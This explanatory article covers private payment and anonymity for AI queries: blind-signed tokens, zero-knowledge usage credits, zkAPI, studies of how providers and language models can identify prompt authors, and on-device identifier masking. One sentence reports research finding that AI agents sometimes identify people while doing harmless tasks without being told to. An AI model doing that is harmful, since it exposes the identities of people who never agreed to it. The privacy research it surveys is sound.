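Subscribers hold only one token at a time. Its visible part contains the model's name and the subscription's end date, which is the same for everyone, such as the first of the month. With each query, the subscriber sends the current token and a new blinded one. The provider returns the answer and its signature on the new token, which the subscriber uses to pay for the next query.

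Mao and colleagues say that for subscriptions, the provider needs a list of used tokens only to stop several people from using one account at once. A commercial provider would probably want the list, because without it a subscriber could give copies of a token to any number of friends. But with a list, a subscriber whose connection drops before the reply arrives is left with only a spent token, so the provider needs a safe way to resend the reply.

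The visible part also divides buyers into smaller groups. With four models, three length limits and twelve expiry dates, 1,000 buyers would fall into 144 groups of about seven each.

To measure the delay, the researchers put GPT-2, a small model from 2019, behind both schemes on a local network and asked the same question ten times. An answer took 45.0 seconds on average without tokens, 47.6 with pay-per-call and 49.8 with a subscription. Signing ten tokens in advance took 3.5 seconds. Much of this delay probably comes from the prototype and its slower RSA signatures. The Brave browser's software uses the faster kind of token, and Chainbound cites a test of it in which signing 30 tokens took about 1.2 milliseconds.

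### Open Anonymity and LLM-Tor

Ken Liu and Erik Chi created the Open Anonymity Project. They call their approach "unlinkable inference", and their chat app uses Cloudflare's Privacy Pass software. The project's *Open Anonymity Station* describes how a query is paid for. An issuer blind-signs tokens, which the project calls tickets. The user gives tickets to a server called a station, which holds the management key of an OpenRouter account. The station checks the tickets and uses the management key to create a short-lived access key for the user. The user's browser then sends the prompt directly to OpenRouter with that access key.

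Prompts don't pass through the station, although the Open Anonymity Project calls it a proxy. The station receives only the tickets and the request for a key. OpenRouter and the host that runs the model can still read the prompt, as the project acknowledges in *oa-chat*. The key they see belongs to the station and doesn't carry the user's name. The browser contacts OpenRouter directly, so OpenRouter also sees the user's network address unless the user adds a proxy or Tor.

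Each chat session gets a new key, so the key doesn't link one session to another. Queries within a session share a key, but the earlier messages resent with each query would link them anyway.

The station's owner controls the OpenRouter account and could change its privacy settings. The project therefore runs a separate verifier that uses OpenRouter's interface to check these settings and who owns the keys. The verifier's code is public and runs in a trusted execution environment.

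According to The Brave Technologist, a university was paying for the queries in May 2026 and the project hadn't set up payments. The project claims that none of its components holds a user's identity, which will be harder to ensure once someone has to process card payments.

prince776's *LLM-Tor* does sell credits. The user pays under their own name, and a desktop app obtains blind-signed tokens and spends them over Tor. Unlike Open Anonymity's station, LLM-Tor's server receives the prompt. It sends the prompt to a moderation service and then to the model's provider, so three parties can read it.

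LLM-Tor attaches two further blind-signed tokens to every request, one that lasts as long as the account and one that changes monthly. These tokens let the server block an abusive user without learning their name, but they also let it link requests from the same person. If the patient once pastes in a CV, the server can connect the name on it to every medical question they have asked. The Open Anonymity Project avoids lasting pseudonyms.

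LLM-Tor's published diagram also shows the server marking a token as spent only after the model has answered. If the software works in that order, someone could send two queries with the same token at the same time, and both might pass the check. Reserving the token before running the model would be safer.

### Value, expiry and batches

Chainbound suggests letting one token represent a fixed amount of computing. This works when the seller knows the price of a request beforehand, but the cost of an AI answer depends on how long it turns out to be. Chainbound leaves this problem open.

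Mao and colleagues charge a fixed price and set a maximum length, which is simple, but a one-line question costs as much as a full-length one. A reply to Crapis and Buterin's proposal suggests several price classes for the lengths of prompts and answers, and estimates that users would pay 20–40% extra for length they don't use. Crapis and Buterin themselves propose using zero-knowledge proofs to give refunds.

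Low-value tokens waste less money, but a long query takes several, and the number can narrow down who sent it. If the firm spends 500 tokens to have one large document analysed, the sender must be someone who has bought at least 500.

*RSA Blind Signature Authorisations*, a suggestion to the AI company Venice, proposes a token with a balance that can pay for many requests until it runs out. This handles varying costs, but makes all the requests paid for with the same token linkable to each other. Cashu's *Routstr* describes a service that accepts Cashu, a digital cash based on blind signatures, for model queries. Users can withdraw what they haven't spent, but automatically returning change after each request is only planned.

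An expiry date keeps the list of spent tokens from growing forever, because the server can delete the list once all the tokens on it have expired. Chainbound also considers a Bloom filter, a compact list that sometimes wrongly marks an unused token as spent, though less often if the filter is larger. If several servers accept tokens, they must all check the same list, or a user could spend the same token once at each server.

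A short expiry period saves storage but forces people to spend their tokens soon after buying them, which makes buyers easier to identify. Buying a large batch in advance helps, especially if everyone buys the same number. But the issuer can't easily cancel a batch if the buyer misuses it. In an example from sysdesign-wiki's summary of an April 2026 Cloudflare post, a client gets 100 tokens and starts consuming too many resources after using two, but the other 98 stay valid. Tokens also work like cash, so a thief who copies them can spend them first.

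### How a buyer can still be identified

Blind signing only makes a token equally likely to belong to any of its possible buyers, so it gives little privacy when there are few of them. Chainbound points out that a separate private plan starts with few buyers, and that few people join a plan that doesn't yet hide them well. A provider could avoid this problem by giving tokens to every customer by default.

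Timing can narrow the set further. If one person buys tokens at 14:00 and someone spends a token at 14:01, the issuer can reasonably guess that they are the same person, particularly if it has made no other recent sales. Buying and spending from the same network address reveals the link immediately. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) therefore requires issuers and users to separate buying from spending, either in time or by connecting through an anonymising service. The user's software can do both by buying tokens early, waiting, and sending queries through a proxy.

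Some websites that use Privacy Pass ask for a token made for the current session, so the user has to get it on the spot. Cryptography Engineering warns that a company that both issues and accepts such tokens could try to link them to users by matching the times of issue and use. This is difficult at Cloudflare, which handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second. A new AI service would have far less traffic, which would make matching easier.

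Volume can also help identify the evaluator. Someone who spends 2,000 tokens in one night is probably one of the few customers who bought that many, even if each token is unlinkable on its own.

A dishonest issuer could also sign each customer's tokens with a different key, so the user's software needs the same check on public keys as with Oblivious HTTP.

### When the user's own software is compromised

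The worked example assumed that the user picks the blinding factor at random. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026) examines what happens if the user's app or device secretly works for the issuer. The app or device replaces the random blinding factor with an encrypted message that looks random to everyone except the issuer.

When someone spends a token, the issuer calculates the blinding factor that would connect each recorded signing session to that token. In the example above, the record of 7 and 28 gave the factor 2 for one token and 26 for the other, and neither looked more likely. With the compromised software, only the right match gives a factor that decrypts properly, so the issuer learns who bought the token. The device can also use the hidden message once to share a key with the issuer, and both then calculate all later blinding factors from that key.

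Kutyłowski and Sobolewski prove that an auditor can't distinguish this from honest use, even with the issuer's private signing keys and a record of the messages. The issuer needs another secret key to read the hidden messages, but can deny that this key exists.

The attack works only if the user's software cooperates with whoever reads the hidden messages, normally the issuer, so a dishonest issuer can't carry it out against honest software. The result is a mathematical construction, not evidence that any company does this. An auditor inspecting the code running on the device might find the change, but inspection is often impractical when the code runs inside a secure chip or the operating system is compromised.

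The attack works against both standard kinds of Privacy Pass token and against Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a proposed extension that lets users show one credential a limited number of times. An independent program between the device and the issuer can defend blind RSA tokens by adding a second random blinding factor and removing it from the reply, which destroys the hidden message but keeps the signature valid. In the example, a program that chose the factor 4 would send the issuer 19 instead of 7, receive 13 and pass 28 back to the device. This defence doesn't work over a secure connection between the device and the issuer, because the program can't change the messages. For the other two kinds of token, Kutyłowski and Sobolewski prove that no such program can stop their attack without making the tokens invalid.

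Users of Open Anonymity and LLM-Tor can reduce this risk because both projects publish their apps' code. Someone who checks the code and runs their own copy on a trustworthy computer doesn't have to trust the project to choose blinding factors honestly. Someone who opens the chat app on the project's website has to trust the code the site sends on each visit.

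## Paying with zero-knowledge usage credits

A blind-signed token has a fixed value, but nobody knows what an AI answer will cost until the model finishes it. In February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Davide Crapis, who leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on decentralised AI, proposed a payment scheme that can handle varying costs. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold in identical copies.

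Each call comes with a zero-knowledge proof that some deposit covers its price. In Crapis and Buterin's example, someone deposits 100 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and makes 500 queries to a model.

### Joining the list of depositors

The money goes into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and pays them out under fixed rules. To register, the user's software picks a long random secret key, *k*, and hashes it to get an identity number, *ID* = H(*k*). Nobody can feasibly compute *k* from *ID*. The software sends *ID* to the contract with the deposit, and the contract adds *ID* to a public list.

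The contract condenses this list into a Merkle tree. With four depositors, it hashes the identity numbers in pairs, which gives H(*ID*<sub>1</sub>, *ID*<sub>2</sub>) and H(*ID*<sub>3</sub>, *ID*<sub>4</sub>). It then hashes those two results together to get a single value, the root. To show that *ID*<sub>3</sub> is on the list, its owner only has to supply *ID*<sub>4</sub> and H(*ID*<sub>1</sub>, *ID*<sub>2</sub>). Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. Each doubling of the list adds one hash, so twenty hashes are enough for a million depositors.

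Those hashes would reveal which depositor is calling if they were sent openly. The user's software keeps them inside a zero-knowledge proof, along with *k* and *ID*, so the server sees only the root and learns that the caller is on the list. The anonymity set is everyone who had deposited by the time that root was computed. It shrinks if deposits differ in size and the server can see the size of the deposit behind a call, so either everyone should deposit the same amount or the proof should hide the amount.

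If the software asks a server for only the hashes it needs, the server learns which deposit the user is about to spend from. The software can avoid this by downloading the whole list.

### What each call proves

The user's software numbers its calls 0, 1, 2 and so on. Crapis and Buterin call this number the ticket index, *i*. Every call has the same maximum price, *C*<sub>max</sub>. The software makes a proof of four statements:

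1. The caller knows a secret key whose *ID* is in the Merkle tree.
2. The refunds that the caller has collected carry the server's valid signature and add up to *R*.
3. The deposit *D* and the refunds cover every ticket so far, including this one, at the maximum price: (*i* + 1) · *C*<sub>max</sub> ≤ *D* + *R*.
4. The caller correctly calculated two numbers from the key and the ticket index. One is the nullifier, a one-time tag for this ticket. The other, *y*, exposes the key if the caller uses the ticket again for a different prompt.

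The software sends the prompt, its hash *x*, the value *y*, the nullifier and the proof. It doesn't reveal the key, the ticket index or the refunds. Unlike a blind-signed token, which a thief could spend on their own prompt, the proof is valid only for that *x*, so a proxy that intercepts it can't use it to pay for a different prompt.

The server checks that the nullifier is not in its list of spent tickets and that the proof is valid. If both are true, it runs the model, works out the actual cost, and signs a refund for the difference between that and *C*<sub>max</sub>. The user's software stores the refund and counts it towards later calls.

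Each refund needs a unique number, or a user could count the same one twice. The proof also has to tie refunds to the user's own key. Otherwise, someone with hundreds of refunds could lend them to a friend with a new deposit.

### How far a deposit goes

For example, a user deposits 100, and each call has a maximum price of 1 and an actual cost of 0.2. The server refunds 0.8 after each call. If the user collects each refund before making the next call, the rule in the third statement applies as follows.

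| Calls already made (*i*) | Refunds (*R*) | Needed: (*i* + 1) · *C*<sub>max</sub> | Available: *D* + *R* | Next call allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| 100 | 80 | 101 | 180 | Yes |
| 400 | 320 | 401 | 420 | Yes |
| 495 | 396 | 496 | 496 | Yes |
| 496 | 396.8 | 497 | 496.8 | No |

The user can make 496 calls, which cost 99.2 in total. The remaining 0.8 would cover the actual cost of four more calls, but it is less than the maximum price of a single call. Without refunds, the deposit would run out after 100 calls.

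The software can also send several calls at once, using the next few tickets, as long as the deposit covers the maximum price of all the calls until the refunds arrive.

A high maximum price ties up money. One participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal needed a budget of over $5 to send requests through OpenRouter that cost about a cent on average. If the maximum price is $5 and each call actually costs one cent, someone who deposits $5 can make only one call, because the remaining $4.99 is less than the maximum. A deposit of $10 would pay for 501 calls.

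### The double-spending trap

A user could try to pay for two prompts with the same ticket. The server would notice the repeated nullifier, but it wouldn't know whom to penalise. Crapis and Buterin therefore use rate-limit nullifiers. These keep users anonymous as long as they use each ticket once, but reveal the secret key of anyone who uses a ticket for two different prompts.

For each ticket, the user's software calculates a number *a* = H(*k*, *i*) and then

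*y* = *k* + *a* · *x*.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope *a* that crosses the vertical axis at *k*. Each prompt gives one point on the line. The nullifier is H(*a*), so it is the same whenever someone uses the same ticket.

Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a very large prime number. Here the prime is 101, the key is 42 and the slope is 17. Suppose the user spends one ticket on two prompts, whose hashes are 5 and 9.

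- First prompt: 42 + 17 × 5 = 127, which leaves 26 when divided by 101.
- Second prompt: 42 + 17 × 9 = 195, which leaves 94.

The server receives the same nullifier twice, with the points (5, 26) and (9, 94). The line through them has slope (94 − 26) ÷ (9 − 5) = 17. It meets the vertical axis at 26 − 17 × 5 = −59, and adding 101 gives 42, the secret key. Anyone who has the key can present it to the contract and claim the deposit, a penalty called slashing.

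A single point doesn't reveal the key. If the server has only (5, 26), the key could be 42 with a slope of 17, but it could also be 16 with a slope of 2 or 11 with a slope of 3. Exactly one slope fits each of the 101 possible keys. Points from different tickets don't help either, because each ticket's slope is a new unknown.

In the real protocol, the slope comes from the key, so an attacker could test a guessed key by computing its slopes. If there were only 101 possible keys, trying them all would take an instant, but a real key has too many possible values for that.

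Resending an identical request, for example after a connection drops, is safe because it produces the same point. But if the user's software changes anything in the request before resending it, such as a timestamp, the server receives a second point. Someone who restores a phone from an old backup could also lose their deposit, because the software might reuse tickets it had already spent.

A double spender loses privacy as well as the deposit. Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the nullifiers of all that user's past tickets and look for them in the server's records. They can also hash *k* to find the user's *ID* on the public list, and then the wallet that made the deposit. If the server has kept the prompts, they can link the patient's whole medical history to that wallet. The same would happen if a thief or an investigator copied the key from the patient's phone. To limit this risk, a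 user can occasionally make a new deposit with a new key, and erase the old key once its deposit is spent.

### An encrypted running total

The proof in the first version grows with every refund. For the last of the 496 calls, it must cover 495 of the server's signatures. Crapis and Buterin therefore added a second version, in which the user keeps only one signed, encrypted total of all refunds. The server can add to this total but cannot read it.

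A Pedersen commitment is one way to do this. It hides a total *R* with a random number *b* by computing *g<sup>R</sup>* × *h<sup>b</sup>*, where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. Multiplying the commitment by *g<sup>r</sup>* adds *r* to the hidden total, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents.

For a small example, take *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. The user has 3 in refunds and picks 4 as the random number.

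- The user's commitment is 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>4</sup> = 648, which leaves 4. The user sends 4.
- The server owes a refund of 2, so it multiplies 4 by 2<sup>2</sup> and gets 16. It signs 16 and sends it back.
- The new commitment contains a total of 5, since 2<sup>5</sup> × 3<sup>4</sup> = 2,592, which also leaves 16.

With the next call, the user proves that they know the total inside a commitment the server has signed, and that this total satisfies the solvency rule. The proof now covers only one signature, however many calls came before. A user can't gain by reusing an older signed total, because refunds only increase the total.

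The commenter omarespejel, a former machine learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, found a flaw in this version. The server has to receive the commitment before it can add a refund. In the example, the server signs 16 after one call and receives 16 with the next, which reveals that both calls came from the same user. omarespejel wrote a short simulation that recovered each user's full chain of calls from the server's records.

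To prevent this, the user can re-randomise the commitment before each call. Multiplying 16 by 3<sup>2</sup> gives 144, which leaves 6. The total inside is still 5, but the random number has changed from 4 to 6. The server can't match the new commitment, 6, to the 16 it signed, because a commitment of 6 could contain any total, such as 0 with the random number 8.

However, the server signed 16, so its signature isn't valid for 6. The user can prove that 16 contains the same total as 6 while keeping 16 and its signature hidden. omarespejel also suggested a type of signature that stays valid when the user re-randomises the signed value. Crapis replied that he had explicitly added re-randomisation to the second version. He also temporarily removed the option of sending several calls at once, because the total changes only after the server has processed each call. An agent that makes many calls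 in parallel would therefore do better with the first version.

### A public deposit

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone can see that a wallet has paid into the contract. If the owner bought the currency on an exchange that checks identity documents, the exchange can connect the wallet to a name. The deposit then shows that this person uses a private AI service, though it doesn't reveal any prompts.

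As with blind-signed tokens, timing can help identify the sender of a query. A commenter gave the example of a developer who deposits 100 USDC and starts making calls within minutes.

The commenter proposed a shielded deposit, which would use a zero-knowledge proof to hide the amount and separate the wallet from the *ID* at the moment of payment. Depositors could also choose to prove that their money is legitimate without revealing which deposit is theirs. The commenter also warned that USDC's issuer can freeze funds at addresses it has blacklisted.

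### Short refunds and fixed price classes

The server sets the charge for each call, and a user can't easily dispute it without giving up their anonymity. In the example above, refunding 0.7 per call instead of 0.8 would reduce the number of calls the user can make from 496 to 331. The user's software could count the words in the answer and notice some overcharging, but it can't count reasoning that the provider doesn't show. The user can stop after the first suspicious refund, which limits the loss to the maximum price of one call.

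omarespejel suggested getting rid of refunds altogether. The user would choose a maximum answer length of 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and pay a flat price for it, plus a flat price for the length class of the prompt. The server would have no refund to understate, and the proof no refunds to add up. All calls in the same class would also look the same on the bill.

omarespejel's estimate of 20–40% extra cost is plausible if users can guess the length of the answer. Each class is twice the size of the one below, so if answers in a class are spread evenly between half its limit and the full limit, they use three quarters of it on average. Users then pay about 33% extra for output.

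The estimate fails when users can't predict the length. A translation that needs 20 tokens would cost about 100 times as much as necessary in the 2,048-token class. The participant who needed $5 for one-cent requests gave a similar figure for the overhead without refunds, and noted that a model might use 100 reasoning tokens on one problem and 100,000 on another. Someone replied that users can tell the model to keep its answers short. That works for a translation, but not for a hard proof that the model has to search for.

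Crapis answered omarespejel's proposal with the second version of the protocol, which doesn't require users to fix the answer length beforehand, but the server still sets the size of each refund. Fixed classes seem better suited to short questions like the patient's, and refunds seem better suited to long tasks whose cost is hard to predict.

### Users who slash themselves

The contract pays the deposit to anyone who presents the secret key, which the user already has. The user could get answers from the server and then use a second wallet to reclaim the deposit.

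One commenter, who had worked for several years on Lightning, a payment network for Bitcoin, showed how this might happen. Suppose a deposit covers 100 calls at a fixed price. If the provider collected all the money at the start, it could keep it without answering any calls. If it collected after every call, each call would need its own blockchain transaction, which would be slow and expensive. So it might collect after every ten calls. A user could then make nine calls and, if they managed to claim the deposit before the provider did, get nine answers for free. The commenter concluded that rate-limit nullifiers work well for limiting use but may be a poor way to pay.

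Another commenter had suggested locking slashed money for a while so the provider can first submit its proofs of unpaid calls. This should work if the contract can check those proofs and the provider submits them in time. A user who slashes themselves also publishes their key, which lets the provider link all their earlier calls. That might deter the patient, but it wouldn't deter someone who only wanted free answers.

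### Why a provider might not want this

Some participants doubted that anyone needs the scheme. One argued that OpenAI already sells credits without a blockchain, and that rules against money laundering would prevent it from serving anonymous customers. The same critic said that most large companies don't mind giving their data to Google or Microsoft, and that governments that need privacy will run their own models. Someone else asked how a provider would handle W-9 forms, on which American taxpayers give their names and tax numbers.

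A supporter of the scheme didn't expect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to adopt it soon, but hoped that privacy-focused services such as Venice would start, companies such as Together AI would follow, and the largest providers would eventually join to avoid losing customers. Another person who replied assumed that an intermediary would accept the anonymous payments and forward the queries to OpenAI or Anthropic under its own account. The provider wouldn't have to change anything, but it could close the intermediary's account if it objected to the arrangement or to what the users asked. Crapis and Buterin add a separate deposit that the server can have burned for misuse.

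Other participants preferred simpler technology. The developers of one service that sends queries to 13 providers wrote a payment system in 290 lines of code on the same day. Customers pay once from a cryptocurrency wallet and then sign each request with it, so the server can see which requests come from the same wallet. The developers argue that their customers want continuity between sessions and that most services don't need zero-knowledge proofs.

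That may be true of their customers, but a wallet signature would link all the patient's queries, just as LLM-Tor's lasting tokens do. With zero-knowledge credits, the provider has to link each query separately, for example by its content or timing. As one reply put it, even if a provider links 80% of someone's requests, the other 20% stay anonymous.

### Working systems and proving times

zkAPI, which the Ethereum Foundation and the Open Anonymity Project launched on 1 October 2026, is the closest thing to a working version. *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026) describes it as an implementation of the February design. Users deposit USDC or ETH, Ethereum's own currency, into a contract, which records the balance as a private note. The user's device makes a zero-knowledge proof that some funded note covers the request. A zkAPI server checks the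 proof and, like Open Anonymity's station, issues a temporary access key for querying the provider directly. The key has a spending limit, and when the key expires, the server deducts what the user spent from the private balance.

This gives users a way to pay, which Open Anonymity's earlier system lacked. It also needs fewer proofs than the February protocol, because one proof pays for a series of calls. However, the provider can link all the calls that use the same key. Keys that expire quickly give more privacy but require more proofs.

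When a nullifier is repeated, zkAPI reveals only that someone tried to spend the same balance twice, according to *Ethereum's zkAPI Brings Private Payments to the AI Economy* (Thompson, 2026), whereas the February protocol reveals the user's key. Existing chat apps and code editors can use zkAPI without major changes because its software imitates the interfaces of OpenAI and of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Thompson calls the system experimental and says questions remain about its reliability, how to settle disputes, and which financial rules apply.

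No public implementation covers the full February protocol, and nobody has published proving times for it. The nearest figures come from RLNJS, a software library for rate-limit nullifiers. In its benchmarks on a Mac with an M2 chip, making a proof takes about 800 milliseconds and checking one takes 130 milliseconds. An extra second is tolerable for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. The load on the server could be more of a problem, because checking 100 calls a second at 130 milliseconds each would keep 13 processor cores busy.

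Those figures cover roughly the first and fourth statements, but not the refunds or the solvency rule. Crapis and Buterin specify a STARK, a kind of proof that relies only on hash functions and needs no secret setup, while RLNJS uses a different kind. A phone would probably take longer than a Mac. The research group behind rate-limit nullifiers has listed the project as inactive, so anyone who builds on its code may have to maintain it themselves.

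A developer at Zeko, another blockchain project, published a demo of most of the February proposal, without rate limits or slashing. The developer said adding them was possible but would make the system more complex and the proofs slower. The demo therefore doesn't show how much complexity and proving time the double-spending trap would add in practice.

Anonymous Credit Tokens, a draft specification from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF, 2026), could handle varying costs without a blockchain. A user with a token worth 100 credits could spend 20 and receive a new token worth 80 as change. The issuer can't link the new token to the old one, and nullifiers prevent anyone from spending a token twice. But the user has to trust the issuer more than in Crapis and Buterin's scheme, where a server that withholds a refund takes at most the price of one call. If the issuer accepts the old token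 and never sends the change, the user loses all 80 credits.

Buterin combines anonymous payment with other privacy protections for his own AI agents. *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents* (Faridi, 2026) describes an experimental program that pays through zkAPI, connects over Tor, and rewrites prompts on Buterin's device before sending them.

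## Removing identifying content from the prompt

A proxy can hide a user's address and anonymous payment can hide their name, but the provider still reads the prompt. Suppose the patient is a vet called Nora Lindqvist, who asks:

> I'm Nora Lindqvist, 43, the only vet on Tarn Island. Dr Okafor at Tarn Clinic started me on sertraline on 3 March. I've been taking ibuprofen for my back too, and now I bruise if I so much as lean on a gate!! Is it the tablets?

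Sertraline is an antidepressant. Taking it with ibuprofen can increase the risk of bleeding, so a good answer depends on both drug names.

This prompt can identify Nora in three ways. It contains explicit identifiers, such as her name, and facts that identify her in combination, such as her job and where she lives. Its writing style may also resemble that of other text she has written.

*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) measures the risk from combined facts by estimating how many people fit a description. It multiplies a population by the share of people with each trait. If a city has 500 vets, one in ten of them takes an antidepressant and one in 25 of those is 43 years old, only two people fit. On Tarn Island, Nora's job alone is enough to identify her.

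### Linking anonymous prompts to known users

Dzung Pham, who led the work on ProxyGPT, has also studied how well a provider could identify people from their prompts alone. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest proxy that removes names, addresses and timing. The provider answers normally but tries to work out who wrote each prompt, and it can compare anonymous prompts with earlier conversations from people's own accounts.

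In closed-set attribution, the provider knows the author is one of its existing users and only has to pick the right one. This could happen with a volunteer network like ProxyGPT. In open-set attribution, the author may not be an existing user, so the provider also has to decide whether to name anyone. The researchers tested the open-set case, which they consider more likely.

Pham and colleagues used two collections of real conversations. WildChat has 172,509 general conversations from 25,357 users, and SWE-Chat has 3,989 conversations between 146 users and AI coding agents. The texts are short, with a median of 45 words in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat. The makers of both collections had already removed the personal details they detected, and Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, web addresses and project names from SWE-Chat.

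The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and the rest as history with known authors, as if everyone had switched to a proxy on the same day. An embedding model turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar conversations had similar lists. The simplest attack attributed each anonymous conversation to the author of the most similar known one.

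The table shows the results when the attacker wrongly names at most 10% of strangers. A known user counts as identified if the attacker correctly attributes at least one of their conversations.

| | SWE-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Known users among the anonymous authors | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
| Known users identified | 50–75% | Up to 10% |
| Identified by random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |

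SWE-Chat was probably easier because it has fewer candidates and about four times as many conversations per user. Developers also tend to work on one project for weeks, so the topic may link their conversations even without the project's name. With only about 30 people to find, the percentages are imprecise.

At the rates in the WildChat result, if 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers used a proxy, the provider would correctly identify up to 100 people and wrongly name up to 100 strangers. A match would be a reason to investigate someone, but poor proof that they wrote the prompt.

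The attack was less accurate when it used older history. Adding more history didn't always improve accuracy, because it also added more candidates. Longer conversations were generally easier to attribute. Pham and colleagues don't break down their results by the number of anonymous prompts each person sent, but people who send more give the attacker more chances. If each conversation had an independent 2% chance of revealing its author, someone with 50 conversations would have a 64% chance of being identified.

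The provider can also group conversations by author without knowing any names. The researchers scored these groupings from 0 to 1, based on how many conversations in a group share an author and how many of each author's conversations are in the same group. The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. If Nora gives her name in one conversation, the provider can then connect her name to the other conversations in the group.

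Rewriting the prompts barely reduced the share of users identified. The researchers tried three defences:

- StyleRemix, which rewrote every prompt in the same formal style.
- The Open Anonymity Project's scrubber, which replaces identifiers with placeholders and removes emoji, catchphrases and unusual punctuation.
- PromptEmbad, the researchers' own method, which adds text claiming that the conversation is about something else, such as beekeeping.

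A defence has to work on all of a user's conversations, because one correct match is enough to identify the user. PromptEmbad disrupted grouping the most, but a provider that looked for the added text could remove it.

The researchers had another AI model rate, from 1 to 5, how much of the original request survived. The scrubber scored about 4.8 on both collections. StyleRemix scored 4.5 on SWE-Chat and 4.2 on WildChat. PromptEmbad scored 5 because it leaves the original text unchanged and the rating ignored added text.

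### How well language models identify people

Language models can both compare texts and reason about clues in them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used them to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They first removed names and links from the forum accounts. One model summarised what each person had revealed, an embedding search found the 100 most similar accounts, and other models chose the best match and gave it a confidence score. When set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the attack found 45.1% of the matches. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

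A larger anonymity set helped less than one might expect:

| Accounts to choose from | Matches found when 90% of guesses are right |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | About 45% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | About 27% |

These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so they were probably easier to find than someone who tries to stay anonymous. They had also revealed more than fits in one prompt. In a separate test on film discussions, the attack found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

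Models that can search the web can identify people without a prepared list of candidates. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published works. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes identify people while doing harmless tasks, without being told to.

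Writing style can be enough to identify a well-known author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft, which it identified as hers. It also identified her from a school progress report and from about 500 words of a fantasy novel. She got the same result with the first passage on a friend's computer and through the API.

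Other writers repeated the test. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), the blogger jefftk found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all named him from three short passages, but none recognised his college application drafts from 2003. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), Stevens says Claude reliably recognised him, although he considers himself a very minor internet personality.

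Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that most people have little to fear from this. Piper's tests partly support him. Claude couldn't name friends of hers who had published little, though it sometimes named other people in their circle. One of her readers suggested that the model might guess Piper more often because it had learned that she plays this guessing game. These informal tests also don't show how often the model names the wrong person. However, Pham and colleagues' results show that a provider with a user's old chats can identify them even if they aren't famous.

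### Masking identifiers on the user's device

The simplest defence is to remove identifiers before sending the prompt. Privacy Filter, a free model that OpenAI (2026) released in April, can do this in a web browser or on a laptop. It looks for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. To use it:

1. Install the filter and run it on the prompt with the command `opf "text of the prompt"`.
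2. Check the result for identifiers it missed, such as initials and unusual names.
3. Remove other revealing facts by hand, such as a job or an employer.
4. Send the masked prompt.

If the filter works as intended, Nora's prompt begins: "I'm [PERSON], 43, the only vet on [ADDRESS]. [PERSON] at Tarn Clinic started me on sertraline on [DATE]." The filter has no label for organisations, so the clinic's name may remain and reveal the island.

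On a large set of synthetic texts, the filter found 98% of the identifying text, and 94% of what it marked was correct. It did much worse on synthetic medical and legal questions, where it found 79.5% and only 41.4% of what it marked was correct, partly because this test counted marking other people's names as a mistake. Further training on a tenth of the available examples raised both figures to about 96%. A hospital could train the filter on its own sample prompts, but Nora probably couldn't. OpenAI warns that the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity and recommends human review for sensitive uses such as medicine and law.

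Even perfect masking would leave facts that can together identify a person. Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *AgentDoxx* with synthetic interviews based on real people. They chose 143 interviews that at least one AI model had already traced to the right person. Twelve model setups identified an average of 75.1% of these people before masking and 62.0% after a program called Presidio masked names and other identifiers. At least one setup succeeded on 85.3% of the masked interviews.

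Users can often leave out much more without getting a worse answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least revealing version of each prompt that gave an equally good answer. In open-ended prompts for GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details and make another 8.6% vaguer. For a very small model, they could delete only 19.3%.

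Running this search before each private query would reveal the original prompt to the provider, because the search compares every answer with the answer to that prompt. When the researchers asked models to choose what to remove without the search, the models often made details vaguer when they could have deleted them.

### Replacing names and restoring them in the answer

If Nora wants a letter to her doctor, the answer has to contain the right names. Her software can replace them before sending the prompt and put them back afterwards:

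1. Give each identifier a placeholder, such as [PERSON_1], and use the same one every time.
2. Save the placeholders and the original text in a table on the user's device.
3. Send the prompt with the placeholders.
4. Find the placeholders in the answer and restore the originals.

The model may alter a placeholder, for example by writing "Person One". The system in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a name only if the placeholder matches the table and passes further checks. Nora would have to correct any remaining placeholders by hand, but the software wouldn't insert a private detail in the wrong place.

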